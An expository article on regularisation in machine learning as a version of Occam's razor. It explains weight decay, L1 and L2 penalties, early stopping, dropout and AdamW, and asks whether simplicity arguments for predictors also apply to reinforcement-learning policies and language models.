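# Regularisation as Occam's razor in machine learning, for predictors and for policies

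## Predictors, policies and overfitting

Occam's razor, named after the fourteenth-century English philosopher William of Ockham, is the principle that one should prefer the simplest of the hypotheses that explain the observations equally well. Scientists have relied on versions of it for centuries, but according to the paper *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, there is no consensus on whether the preference for simplicity has a metaphysical, epistemic or merely pragmatic justification.

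Machine learning has a working counterpart of the razor in regularisation. A regulariser is anything that engineers add to training so that it favours some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. The section *Overfitting* in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* moves directly from the razor to the method. It starts from the preference for simpler models, and then asks the learner to minimise

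(total error on the examples) + λ × (penalty for complexity)

where the number λ sets how much fit to give up for simplicity. Two of the best-known regularisers for neural networks are weight decay, which shrinks the network's parameters slightly at every step of training, and early stopping, which ends training before the fit is as close as it could be. Both are easiest to understand in networks that predict. But a network can also choose actions, such as moves in a game or the movements of a robot, and it is less obvious that a rule about which explanation to believe has anything to offer a system whose job is to act.

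### Weights, loss and overfitting

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable parameters, called weights. It takes in a list of numbers, which might represent the pixels of an image or the pieces on a chessboard, multiplies and adds them in successive layers with a simple nonlinear step in between, and outputs another list of numbers. The pattern of layers, called the architecture, allows for many different functions, and the weights determine which one the network computes.

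Training sets the weights. The engineer first picks a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right ones on the training examples. Where the output is a quantity, the squared difference will do. Where it is a set of probabilities, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to what really happened: a network that gave the true outcome a probability of 0.5 incurs a loss of 0.69, and one that gave it 0.01 incurs 4.6. Gradient descent then lowers the loss step by step. The algorithm works out how the loss would change if each weight rose a little (the gradient, ∇L) and moves every weight a short way in the direction that reduces it:

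w ← w − η ∇L(w)

Here w stands for all the weights, and the learning rate η sets the length of the step. Training repeats this step many thousands of times, usually on a small random batch of examples each time.

The goal of training is generalisation, which means good performance on cases that training did not include. A low loss on the training examples does not establish this, since a lookup table could achieve it. Researchers therefore hold some data back as a test set and compare the error on it with the error on the training set. A model overfits when fitting the training examples more closely makes it less accurate on new ones.

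A standard example uses ten points. Each has a position x between 0 and 1 and a height equal to sin(2πx), one full wave, plus a little random noise. Suppose someone who does not know about the sine fits polynomials to the points by minimising the sum of squared errors. A straight line misses the wave, and a cubic follows it well. A polynomial of degree nine has ten coefficients, as many as there are points, so it can pass through all ten with zero training error. But it swings wildly between them, and its error on a hundred fresh points from the same source is far larger than the cubic's. The straight line's coefficients are about 0.8 and −1.3, while the largest coefficient of the degree-nine polynomial exceeds a million in absolute value, because only huge terms that nearly cancel can make the curve pass through every noisy point.

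Every cubic is also a polynomial of degree nine with six coefficients equal to zero, so the better curve was among the candidates for the degree-nine fit. Least squares gives the wiggly curve instead because that curve passes through all ten points, while the cubic leaves small errors. The degree-nine polynomial stays close to the sine when fitted to a hundred points, but with only ten we need a criterion other than fit to choose between the curves, and a regulariser provides one.

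### One network, two jobs

A predictor, which learning theorists also call a hypothesis, is a function that forecasts what will be observed, and it is judged by its accuracy. A policy is a function from situations to actions, or to probabilities of actions, and it is judged by the reward it earns. A network's architecture does not determine whether it is a predictor or a policy.

A chess network can take in a position and output a probability for every legal move. If it has learnt to predict masters' moves, it is a predictor, and an output of 0.6 for a knight move means that a master would play the move about six times in ten. A good predictor gives a high probability to a bad move if masters tend to play it. If the network has learnt to win, it is a policy, and 0.6 is how often the network itself will play the move, so a high probability on a losing move is a fault.

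In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) used a network architecture designed for winning at chess to predict human moves instead. They took the architecture of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source version of DeepMind's AlphaZero, and trained it on games between people on the website Lichess. The resulting model, Maia, matched human moves much more often than either Leela or Stockfish, the leading conventional engine. They trained nine versions of Maia on games from different skill bands, and each was most accurate for players near the band it was trained on. Leela's accuracy hardly varied with the players' skill.

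*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) uses a single architecture both to predict human chess moves and to play. The predictor, Maia-3, matches 57.1% of human moves. Using the architecture in Leela raised its playing strength by over 100 Elo points, and versions of Leela that contained it beat Stockfish in several computer tournaments.

Leela is an impure example of a policy in that comparison, because its network is trained as a predictor. Leela examines many possible continuations before each move, and this search plays better than the network does alone. Monroe and colleagues explain that the network learns to predict which moves the search chose and who won the game. It therefore learns to predict a stronger player, and acts as a policy only when somebody uses it to choose moves. Because the name "policy network" is a poor guide to how the weights were trained, anyone who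 wants to know whether engineers regularise policies has to look at the loss.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a policy without a supply of right answers. The learner, or agent, tries actions in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each. One run from start to finish, such as a whole game, is an episode. The agent's aim is the return, the sum of the rewards still to come, in which later rewards usually count for less:

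G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives on the third step adds 0.81 to the return. In chess, the natural reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw or any move before the end of the game.

Policy gradient methods adjust the weights directly so as to raise the expected return. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the European Go champion in 2015, shows how close such a method can be to ordinary prediction. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, first trained a 13-layer network on 30 million positions to predict the moves of expert players, and it got 57.0% of them right on a held-out test set. They then made a second network with the same structure and the same starting weights, and trained it to win games against earlier versions of itself.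 With p(a|s) for the probability that the network gives to move a in position s, the two kinds of training step are:

- predictor: change the weights in proportion to ∇ log p(a|s), where a is the move that the expert played
- policy: change the weights in proportion to z ∇ log p(a|s), where a is the move that the network itself played, and z is 1 if it went on to win and −1 if it lost

The only new factor in the formula is z. Training on an expert's move always makes that move more probable, while training on the network's own move makes it more probable after a win and less probable after a loss. The larger change is that a policy produces its own data, whereas a predictor learns from a fixed record of what others did. Each change to the policy's weights therefore also changes the positions it will learn from next, and it can learn that a move is good only by trying it.

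The second network won more than 80% of its games against the first. Without any search, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program, while the best earlier network trained only on prediction had won 11%. Yet the predictor worked better than the stronger policy inside AlphaGo's search. Silver and colleagues presume that this is because humans choose varied promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) describes a similar split in AlphaGo Zero, a successor that learnt from self-play alone. Its network became about 500 Elo points stronger than one that had learnt from human games, and better at predicting who would win, but it was worse at predicting human moves throughout training.

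### The predictors inside an agent

Policy gradient steps are noisy. The factor z credits every move of a won game, blunders included, and it takes many games for the errors to average out. Many agents reduce the noise with a second network, the value network, which estimates v(s), the return to expect from situation s if the current policy carries on from there. In this actor-critic arrangement the policy is the actor and the value network the critic. After each action the algorithm computes

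δ = R + γ v(s′) − v(s)

where R is the reward that has just arrived and s′ the new situation. Suppose that the critic's estimate was 0.2 before a move and is 0.6 after it, with no reward in between and no discounting. Then δ is 0.4: the move turned out better than the critic had forecast. The algorithm makes that move more probable in the actor and raises the critic's estimate for the earlier position. A negative δ has the opposite effect on both.

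The critic is a predictor, because it forecasts a quantity rather than choosing actions, and its loss is the error of that forecast. Some agents also contain a model of the environment, another predictor, which forecasts the next situation. A reinforcement learning agent therefore often consists of a policy and one or more predictors, and the predictors can overfit just as the polynomial did.

AlphaGo's value network overfitted. It had a critic's task of forecasting results, though it was not strictly a critic, since its designers trained it after the policy and used it to guide the search. When Silver and colleagues trained it on complete human games, its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training set and 0.37 on the test set. Successive positions in a game of Go differ by one stone and share the same result, so the network had memorised the results of games instead of learning to judge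 positions. Silver and colleagues fixed this with better data, using 30 million positions that each came from a different game of self-play. The errors were then 0.226 on the training set and 0.234 on the test set.

Overfitting is harder to define for the policy itself. A policy can adapt too closely to one opponent and fail against others, so AlphaGo's designers drew opponents at random from a pool of earlier versions of the network. But an agent that will only ever work in its training environment has no separate test on which it could do worse.

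### From predicting text to choosing it

A language model may be first a predictor and then a policy. In pretraining, it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. This produces the base model. Developers often continue with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. It is still learning by prediction, with the same loss, but from text that someone has selected as worth imitating.

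Reinforcement learning then makes the model a policy. The situation is the prompt and the answer so far, the action is the next token, and the episode is a complete answer. The reward is a score for that answer, for instance 1 if a checking program accepts the solution to a mathematics problem and 0 otherwise. The network still outputs a probability for every token, but those probabilities now determine what the model writes, and training no longer rewards them for matching text written by others. As in AlphaGo, the policy starts from the predictor's weights, including any effects the regularisers had on them during pretraining.

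### Practice and justification

For a long time, engineers mostly did not apply the same regularisers to policies as to predictors. *Regularization Matters in Policy Optimization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2019) observed that penalties on large weights were routine in supervised learning, where a network learns from examples with known answers, but largely absent from deep reinforcement learning, and that a popular library of reinforcement learning code left them out. The paper suggested a possible reason, which is that researchers usually train and evaluate an agent in the same environment, so there is no gap between training and test for a regulariser to close.

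The other question is whether the reason for preferring simple predictors also justifies preferring simple policies. The argument against the degree-nine polynomial was that it had fitted noise and would forecast badly. A comparable argument against a complicated policy would have to show that it can be expected to earn less reward than a simple one, and whether any general argument of that kind exists is disputed. Engineers' practice does not settle the dispute. An engineer might use weight decay on a policy only because it keeps training stable, which would not be evidence of an Occam's razor for policies. Most engineers could also have ignored a sound reason to prefer simple policies.

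## How weight decay, early stopping and dropout restrain a predictor

The degree-nine polynomial overfitted because least squares did not penalise its very large coefficients. The most direct remedy is to add a penalty on coefficient size to the loss.

### Shrinking the weights

The L2 penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, so that training minimises

L(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

Here ‖w‖² is short for w₁² + w₂² + … over all the weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient of the new loss is ∇L(w) + λw, and a step of gradient descent becomes

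w ← w − η(∇L(w) + λw) = (1 − ηλ)w − η∇L(w)

The right-hand form explains the name weight decay. Each step multiplies every weight by a number just below 1 and applies the usual correction for errors. If η and λ are both 0.1, the multiplier is 0.99, and a weight that has no effect on the original loss halves in about 69 steps. A weight that does improve the fit settles where the shrinkage and the correction balance.

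Statisticians had long used the same penalty in linear regression, under the name ridge regression, and it has a Bayesian interpretation. Suppose that, before seeing any data, we take each weight to be a random draw from a Gaussian (normal) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of the weights given the data is proportional to P(data | w) × P(w). Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum:

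−log P(w | data) = −log P(data | w) + ‖w‖²/(2σ²) + constant

The first term on the right is the logarithmic loss, summed over the training examples. The second is an L2 penalty with λ = 1/σ². The weights that minimise the penalised loss are therefore the most probable weights given the data and this prior, and a stronger penalty corresponds to a firmer belief that the weights are near zero. With σ = 1, a coefficient of one million adds 500 billion to the total, far more than fitting ten points more closely could subtract.

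More data weaken the influence of the prior, because the first term grows with every example and the second does not. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* shows that in the simplest case, where a predictor only estimates the average of some numbers, the penalty has the same effect as adding λ imaginary examples with the value zero. But engineers usually average the loss over the examples rather than summing it. The matching penalty is then 1/(nσ²) for n examples, so keeping λ fixed as n grows amounts to assuming an ever narrower prior.

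MacKay (1991), in *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets*, located Occam's razor in the comparison of whole models rather than in a prior belief that the weights are probably small. The "evidence" for a model is the probability it gives to the observed data, averaged over all the weights that its prior allows. A model that can produce a thousand different data sets equally often gives each a probability of 0.001, while a model that can produce only ten gives each 0.1. If both models can produce the observed data, the evidence favours the less flexible one by 100 to 1, even without a prior preference for simple models. MacKay's 1992 companion paper, *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, applied the same calculation to the choice between networks and to the strength of weight decay.

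### Setting weights to exactly zero

The L1 penalty replaces the squares with absolute values, λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + …). An L2 penalty pulls on a weight in proportion to its size, so the pull fades as the weight approaches zero and never takes it all the way. The pull of an L1 penalty is λ however small the weight is. Since a plain gradient step could overshoot zero, the textbook follows each ordinary step with an update that stops there:

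w ← sign(w) × max(0, |w| − ηλ)

If a single weight has a loss of ½(w − 0.05)², its best value on the data alone is 0.05. With λ = 0.1, the L2 penalty moves the minimum to 0.045 and the L1 penalty moves it to exactly 0. L1 reaches zero because, as the weight increases from zero, the loss initially falls at a rate of only 0.05 while the penalty rises at a rate of 0.1. If the best value is 2 instead, L2 gives 1.82 and L1 gives 1.9. L1 thus sets small weights to zero and shrinks large ones less than L2 does. An input whose weights are all zero has no effect on the network's output, so engineers can use L1 to identify which inputs matter.

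The matching prior is the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails than the Gaussian. Williams (1994), in *Bayesian Regularisation and Pruning using a Laplace Prior*, argued that it suits neural network weights better than the Gaussian does. After training with it, the nonzero weights all have the same sensitivity, meaning that a small change in any of them would alter the error on the data at the same rate. Weights that cannot reach this sensitivity become zero.

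### Directions that the data barely determine

An L2 penalty shrinks some combinations of weights more than others, because the data constrain some combinations more tightly. Suppose that a linear model predicts house prices from floor area and number of rooms, which tend to rise together. If we scale the two inputs suitably, weights of 1 and 1 make nearly the same predictions as weights of 1,001 and −999. The loss is therefore steep in the direction that changes the sum of the weights and almost flat in the direction that changes their difference.

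Near its minimum w*, the loss along one direction is approximately a parabola, L(w*) + (h/2)(w − w*)², where the curvature h measures how steep it is. With a suitable choice of directions (the eigenvectors of the matrix of second derivatives), we can treat each one separately. Under an L2 penalty we then have to minimise

(h/2)(w − w*)² + (λ/2)w²

The derivative is zero where h(w − w*) + λw = 0, which gives

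w = h/(h + λ) × w*

In each direction, the penalty multiplies the best-fitting value by h/(h + λ). With λ = 0.1, the well-determined sum (h = 1) keeps about 0.91 of its value, while the poorly determined difference (h = 0.01) keeps about 0.09. Adding these fractions over all directions gives the effective number of parameters, MacKay's measure of how many parameters the data determine. Here it is 1.0 out of two.

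The shrinkage helps because noise in the data does most harm in the flat directions, where the best fit can move a long way with little change in the loss. In linear regression with n examples and noise of variance s², the noise gives the fitted weight a variance of s²/(nh). If s²/n is 0.1 and the true weight is 1 in both directions, the expected squared error of the weight without a penalty is 0.1 in the steep direction and 10 in the flat one. With λ = 0.1, the errors fall to 0.09 and 0.91. The estimate in the flat direction is now much too small on average, but it varies much less from one data set to the next. Bishop and Bishop (2024), in *Deep Learning*, describe this as accepting some bias in return for less variance.

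The penalty improves the predictions less than it improves the weights, because changing the weights along flat directions hardly affects the output for inputs like those in training. On such inputs, the expected squared error due to wrong weights falls from 0.20 to 0.10. An unpenalised model does far worse on an unusual input, such as a huge house with two rooms.

In 1991 Krogh and Hertz, in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, gave an analysis of this kind for neural networks. If the training set leaves some direction wholly undetermined (h = 0), the loss has a valley of equally good solutions. The formula gives w = 0 in that direction for any positive λ, so even a tiny penalty selects the solution with the smallest weights. In a linear network, they found, this is the best choice on average. They also calculated the best λ when the targets are noisy. It is the variance of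 the noise divided by the average squared size of the true weights, the same ratio that the Bayesian derivation gives for a squared-error loss. (In the house example, where the loss is an average over n examples, the rule gives 0.1.)

Krogh and Hertz had no such proof for networks with hidden layers, where the valleys curve and there may be several of them. They still thought it sensible to take the solution with the smallest weights, calling it "the one that Ockham would probably have chosen". This assumes that small weights make a simple function, which is a separate question.

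In "A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization", Krogh and Hertz tested weight decay on NetTalk, the task of learning to pronounce English words from their spelling. Their network had about 8,400 weights and was trained on 400 to 5,000 words. A decay coefficient λ of only 0.00008 clearly lowered its squared error on 1,000 other words, although the share of wrong sounds improved less. The network without decay was worse even at its best point in training, so stopping it early would not have closed the gap.

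### Stopping before the minimum

To stop early, engineers set aside part of the training data as a validation set and measure the error on it at intervals, saving the weights whenever the error reaches a new low. The lecture slides *Introduction to Machine Learning* suggest, for example, training on two thirds of the data and validating on the rest. When the error has not improved for a set number of checks (the "patience"), the engineers stop training and restore the best saved weights. Early stopping adds no penalty to the loss, but it holds back the same directions as an L2 penalty.

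To see why, start gradient descent at w = 0 on the parabola. The gradient is h(w − w*), so each step multiplies the remaining distance to w* by 1 − ηh. After t steps, a fraction (1 − ηh)^t of the distance remains, and therefore

w = [1 − (1 − ηh)^t] × w*

Training fits the steep directions of the loss quickly and the flat ones slowly, so stopping early leaves the flat ones barely fitted.

The two fractions also match roughly in size. In a very flat direction, t steps of gradient descent keep about ηth of the best-fitting value, while the penalty keeps about h/λ. These agree if

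λ = 1/(ηt)

so doubling the number of steps is like halving the penalty. With a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 steps, the matching λ is 0.1:

| Curvature h | Fraction kept by the L2 penalty | Fraction kept by early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 0.01 | 0.091 | 0.095 |

Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, measured how closely the two methods match in linear regression when the steps are very small. Early stopping always keeps between 1 and 1.30 times as much as the matching penalty, so the expected squared error of its weights is at most 1.69 times the penalty's. When each method is tuned as well as possible and the error is averaged over true weights with no preferred direction, the factor is at most 1.22. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 inputs, the lowest errors of the two methods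 differed by less than 0.4%.

Ali and colleagues also proved that the stopped solution exactly minimises a different penalised loss, in which the strength of the penalty varies with direction. In the example above, the strength would be 0.095 where h = 0.01 and about 0.00003 where h = 1. Early stopping therefore has an exact Gaussian prior of its own in this setting. But the shape of that prior depends on the training inputs and the number of steps, so it is hard to regard as a belief anyone held before seeing the data.

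The derivation assumed that the weights start at zero, but real networks start from random weights or from the result of earlier training. Training then moves the weights towards w* from that starting point, so early stopping favours solutions near the start, whereas weight decay pulls the weights towards zero wherever they began. The two methods can therefore have different effects on a policy that starts from a predictor's weights. The usual stopping rule also needs held-out data, which may not be available for a policy.

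### Dropout, noise and extra data

*Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) describes a method that restrains a network during training by switching off each hidden unit with some probability, often a half, for every training example. The remaining "thinned" network makes a prediction, and the error is used to update only that network's weights. A network with n units contains 2ⁿ thinned networks, which share the same weights. After training, every unit is active, and each unit's outgoing weights are multiplied by p, the probability that the unit was kept during training. This approximates averaging the predictions of all the thinned networks.

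Srivastava and colleagues argued that dropout works by breaking up elaborate arrangements among many units, which can fit accidents of the training set. These arrangements fail when dropout removes any of their units, so each unit has to learn something useful whichever others remain. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the best earlier error for an ordinary network was 1.60%. A network with dropout got 1.35%, but it was also larger, so the comparison isn't quite clean. A much bigger network with dropout, which had over 65 million weights, reached 0.95% after training on only 60,000 images. It also used a cap on the size of the weights entering each unit, but it needed no early stopping.

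In a linear model, random disturbance turns out to be a penalty on weights after all. Suppose that we add fresh noise of variance s² to every input each time the model sees an example. Averaged over the noise, the squared error is

(y − w·x)² + s²‖w‖²

where y is the right answer and w·x the model's prediction without noise. The second term is an L2 penalty. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, made a similar calculation for dropout on the inputs. If each input survives with probability p, and we divide the survivors by p to keep the average unchanged, the extra term is

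((1 − p)/p) × (w₁²x₁² + w₂²x₂² + …)

Dropout does not penalise a weight on examples where its input is zero. In linear regression, this merely amounts to an L2 penalty after rescaling the inputs. In logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, the penalty is also smaller where the prediction is confident. Dropout therefore penalises large weights less on rare but informative inputs, such as an unusual word that identifies the subject of a document. Wager and colleagues simulated a task with 50 informative inputs, each active 4% of the time, among 1,000 useless ones. On test examples with an active informative input, the model trained with dropout was right 73% of the time and the one trained with an L2 penalty 66%. Over all test examples, the difference was smaller, at 55% against 53%.

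In deep networks, dropout stops resembling weight decay. According to *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks* (2016), multiplying the weights of one layer by a constant and dividing those of another by the same constant does not change dropout's effect, though it can greatly alter the sum of squared weights. Dropout's effective penalty, the difference between the loss with and without dropout, can also be negative, which a sum of squared weights cannot.

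Data augmentation does not penalise weights either. Engineers add altered copies whose right answers they know to the training examples. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after a shift of a few pixels, and a Go position has the same winner after a quarter turn of the board. Training on these copies penalises a network whose answer changes when it should not. The method depends on knowledge of the subject, which a general preference for simplicity does not supply.

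### Weight decay with Adam

Weight decay is equivalent to an L2 penalty under plain gradient descent, which few engineers now use for large networks. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) points out that the two differ even with momentum, a common method that carries part of the previous step into the next. The difference is larger with Adam, a popular algorithm that divides each weight's gradient by √v, where v is a running average of that weight's squared gradient. This makes weights with large and small gradients move at similar speeds.

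If the loss contains an L2 penalty, the penalty's gradient λw goes through the same division. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, proposed applying the decay separately, in a variant that they named AdamW. With g for the gradient of the original loss, and leaving out some of Adam's details, the two updates are:

- Adam with an L2 penalty: w ← w − η(g + λw)/√v
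- AdamW: w ← w − ηg/√v − ηλw

Suppose two weights both equal 1, but √v is 10 for the first and 0.01 for the second. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, the L2 penalty shrinks the first by 0.00001 per step and the second by 0.01, a thousand times as much. AdamW shrinks both by 0.0001. Loshchilov and Hutter noted that common software libraries had implemented the L2 penalty, often under the name "weight decay". On image classification, AdamW cut test error by a relative 15%. It has since become widespread, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as a typical λ for language models.

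The change breaks the exact Bayesian interpretation. AdamW settles where its two terms cancel, at g = −λ√v w, while an ordinary L2 penalty puts the minimum of the loss at g = −λw. AdamW therefore acts as if each weight had its own penalty of strength λ√v. If v were fixed in advance, this would still correspond to a Gaussian prior, with a narrower distribution for weights that have large gradients. But a prior must be fixed before seeing the data, and v depends on the training data and changes at every step. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) also concludes that decoupled weight decay breaks the classical interpretation.

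Loshchilov and Hutter report another Bayesian justification, due to Laurence Aitchison, which treats training as an attempt to track the best value of each weight while the other weights change. Decay then represents an assumption about how that best value drifts between steps, which gives no reason to expect the right function to have small weights. It is also uncertain why AdamW works better. *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) suggests that it makes the weights in different parts of a network change direction at similar rates, which would help optimisation for reasons unrelated to Occam's razor.

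An experiment on image classifiers casts doubt on the penalty explanation more generally. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, trained the same network with the same weight decay and several initial learning rates, then lowered the rate to a common value. The runs ended with equal training losses and equal sums of squared weights, and so with equal penalised losses, but those with large initial rates had the lowest test errors. On their account, decay stops the weights from growing, which keeps the training loss from approaching zero. Random differences between batches therefore continue to disturb the weights, and this noise steers the network towards solutions whose outputs are less sensitive to small changes in the weights. D'Angelo and colleagues conclude that weight decay is never useful as an explicit regulariser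 in modern deep learning. However, their comparison shows only that the final size of the weights cannot explain differences between runs in which it was the same. It could still matter between runs in which it differed.

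## Whether small weights make a simple function

Krogh and Hertz thought that Ockham would have chosen the network with the smallest weights. Their preference is a form of Occam's razor only if small weights make a simple function, and researchers use "simple" in at least four senses:

- Parameter count is the number of adjustable weights. A cubic has four and a polynomial of degree nine has ten.
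- Weight norm is the overall size of the weights. An L2 penalty measures it by the sum of their squares.
- Description length is the number of bits needed to specify the function in a fixed code. With the shortest possible program it is the Kolmogorov complexity, K(f).
- Smoothness is how gently the output changes with the input. Researchers measure it by how much the slope varies, or by how far low frequencies dominate when they write the function as a sum of waves.

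The cubic fitted to the noisy sine wave was simpler than the degree-nine polynomial in all four senses, but the measures often rank functions differently. For example, two graphs might each be made of straight pieces with 1,000 kinks. One is a regular sawtooth whose slope alternates between 1 and −1. A one-line program can draw it, although its slope changes by 2,000 in total. The other is nearly flat, and at each kink its slope rises or falls by 0.001, depending on a coin toss. Its slope changes by only 1 in total, but hardly any sequence of 1,000 coin tosses can be produced by a program much shorter than 1,000 bits. The sawtooth is therefore simpler by description length but not by smoothness.

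Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes it by at most a constant, the length of a translator between them. That constant matters little for long programs, but it can change which of two functions with short programs counts as simpler. No algorithm can compute K(f) for every f, so experimenters approximate it with a compression program.

### The rescaling objection

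One objection to treating the weight norm as a measure of simplicity is that networks with different norms can compute the same function. Most modern networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs) or close relatives of them. A ReLU outputs max(0, z), where z is the weighted sum of its inputs plus an adjustable constant called the bias. For any positive c, max(0, cz) equals c × max(0, z). We can therefore multiply a ReLU's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10 without changing the function the network computes. If the unit has one incoming and one outgoing weight, both equal to 1, the sum of their squares rises from 2 to 100.01.

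The minimum norm over all networks that compute a function depends only on the function, and minimising the loss plus an L2 penalty in effect penalises this minimum. If a network's layers are out of balance, another network computes the same function with the same loss and a smaller penalty, so the unbalanced network cannot minimise the total. For a unit with incoming weight u and outgoing weight v, rescaling leaves the product uv fixed, and u² + v² reaches its minimum of 2|uv| when u and v are equal in size. Because this minimum contains an absolute value rather than a square, the L2 penalty on single weights acts like an L1 penalty on whole units and favours networks in which few units contribute to the output.

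Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, calculated this minimum for functions of one input. They considered ReLU networks with one hidden layer and any number of units, and left the biases out of the penalty. Half the smallest possible sum of squared weights is

max( ∫ |f″(x)| dx , |f′(−∞) + f′(∞)| )

The integral is the total change in slope. The other term matters for almost straight functions, which still need weights to give them a slope. The penalty is therefore 2,000 for the sawtooth and 1 for the random graph, if the graph starts out flat. In these networks, small weights make a function smooth but do not give it a short description.

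Savarese and colleagues also showed that joining neighbouring data points with straight lines gives an exact fit with the smallest possible norm. On the ten noisy sine points, such a curve would still fit the noise, but it would not swing wildly between the points as the polynomial did. Other curves can have the same norm. When they trained networks with 20 and 100 hidden units on another set of ten points, with a very weak penalty, the two networks learned different curves but both reached the minimum of 4.35, so the larger network was no more complex by this measure. *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (Ongie, Willett and colleagues, 2019) extended the result to functions of several inputs. With d inputs, the corresponding measure of smoothness involves derivatives of order d + 1.

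### Weight norm and program length

A network with one hidden layer needs a separate unit for every kink in the sawtooth, whereas a program can draw one tooth and repeat it. A network that can also repeat its own steps might therefore have a norm that follows program length. Musat proved this for looped transformers. A transformer is the architecture behind most language models, and the looped kind applies the same block of layers again and again. Its working text grows by one symbol at each pass and serves as memory, so with suitable weights it can carry out any computation. Musat also assumes constant precision, meaning that every weight is a whole multiple of some fixed step δ. The theorem is then

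(minimum sum of squared weights) / δ² ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f)

where ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. If the shortest program for a function has 1,000,000 bits, log₂ K is about 19.9 and the right-hand side is about 50,000. By this formula, the cheapest network costs as much as 50,000 weights of the smallest nonzero size, and each of them accounts for about 20 bits of the program.

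A weight that can only be δ or −δ holds one bit in its value, and the other bits come from its position. Locating the only nonzero entry in a 1,000 by 1,000 table of weights takes about 20 bits. Musat uses this fact in both directions of the proof.

In one direction, a network with a small norm gives a short program. Let N be the network's sum of squared weights divided by δ². Every nonzero weight has size at least δ and so adds at least 1 to N, which means there are at most N of them. After deleting the units that receive no input, we can write the network as a program that consists of a fixed simulator for looped transformers and a list of the nonzero weights. Each entry needs about log₂ N bits for its position and a few more for its value, so the program has roughly N log₂ N bits. K(f) is the length of the shortest program for f, so it cannot exceed this, and a function with a high K(f)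 cannot have a network with a very small norm.

The other direction turns a program into a network. Musat stores the program's bits in the pattern of nonzero entries in a large, mostly empty matrix. There are enough ways to place the entries for every program of a given length to have its own pattern. A small circuit with a row pointer and a column pointer reads one entry on each pass and copies the program into the working text. Another fixed set of weights, the interpreter, then runs the program. As the program gets longer, the weights in the reader and the interpreter become negligible next to those in the matrix.

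The result is asymptotic and converges slowly. For a program of a million bits, the dimensions in Musat's proof give a matrix with about 2,500 rows and 375,000 nonzero entries, more than seven times the limiting figure of 50,000. Better dimensions would need fewer entries, but 50,000 is not a reliable estimate at that size. Even for a trillion bits, the same formulas give about twice the limiting figure.

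The theorem also concerns only the best possible network. Gradient descent may never find it, and Musat does not analyse training. Even a perfect optimiser would need the right penalty. Musat shows that minimising the penalised loss compresses the data and the function almost as well as possible if λ is about log₂ C / δ², where C is the best achievable total length in bits and the loss is also in bits. If C is a million bits, each weight of size δ adds about 20 bits to the penalised loss. The right λ therefore depends on the complexity of the task, which the engineer does not know, though a rough estimate of C is enough because only its logarithm matters.

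The connection is weaker still for the Bayesian reading of weight decay, in which an L2 penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior. Ray Solomonoff's universal prior, a formal version of Occam's razor from the 1960s, gives each function a probability that halves with every extra bit of K(f). Musat doubts that a prior favouring small weights is equivalent to this one. Musat considers larger and larger looped networks whose weights are drawn independently at random. Networks with small norms almost never occur if the expected number of nonzero weights grows without limit, and almost no network ever outputs anything if that number stays finite. Musat calls these findings preliminary and leaves open whether the priors with unlimited nonzero weights could still favour short programs.

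### Information hidden in small weights

Musat's proof relies heavily on constant precision. If there were no smallest step between weight values, a single tiny weight could store any amount of information in its decimal places while adding almost nothing to an L2 penalty.

In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) tested whether penalties on weight size preserve a simple and correct solution. They used recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry a memory forward, and six artificial languages, such as strings of correctly matched brackets. For each language, they started with a network that gave every possible next symbol its true probability, then let an evolutionary search alter it under different penalties. Their description-length penalty counted the bits needed to write down the network,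 with each weight as a fraction. Under this code, 0.1 (1/10) is simpler than the smaller number 0.02234 (1,117/50,000).

For strings with one kind of bracket, the perfect network took 113 bits to describe. The results of the search were:

| Penalty | Bits to describe the network | Training loss against the true grammar's | Test loss against the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description length | 113 | 0.0% | +0.1% |
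| L1 | 753 | −3.6% | +7.5% |
| L2 | 1,140 | −4.2% | +10.7% |
| None, with a cap on size | 353 | −2.5% | +15.1% |

With the L2 penalty, the search found a network ten times as long as the perfect one. It fitted the training strings better than the true grammar does, so it overfitted. It still did better on the test than the unpenalised network. But with two kinds of bracket, the L2 network was further from the optimum (21.3%) than the unpenalised one (12.5%).

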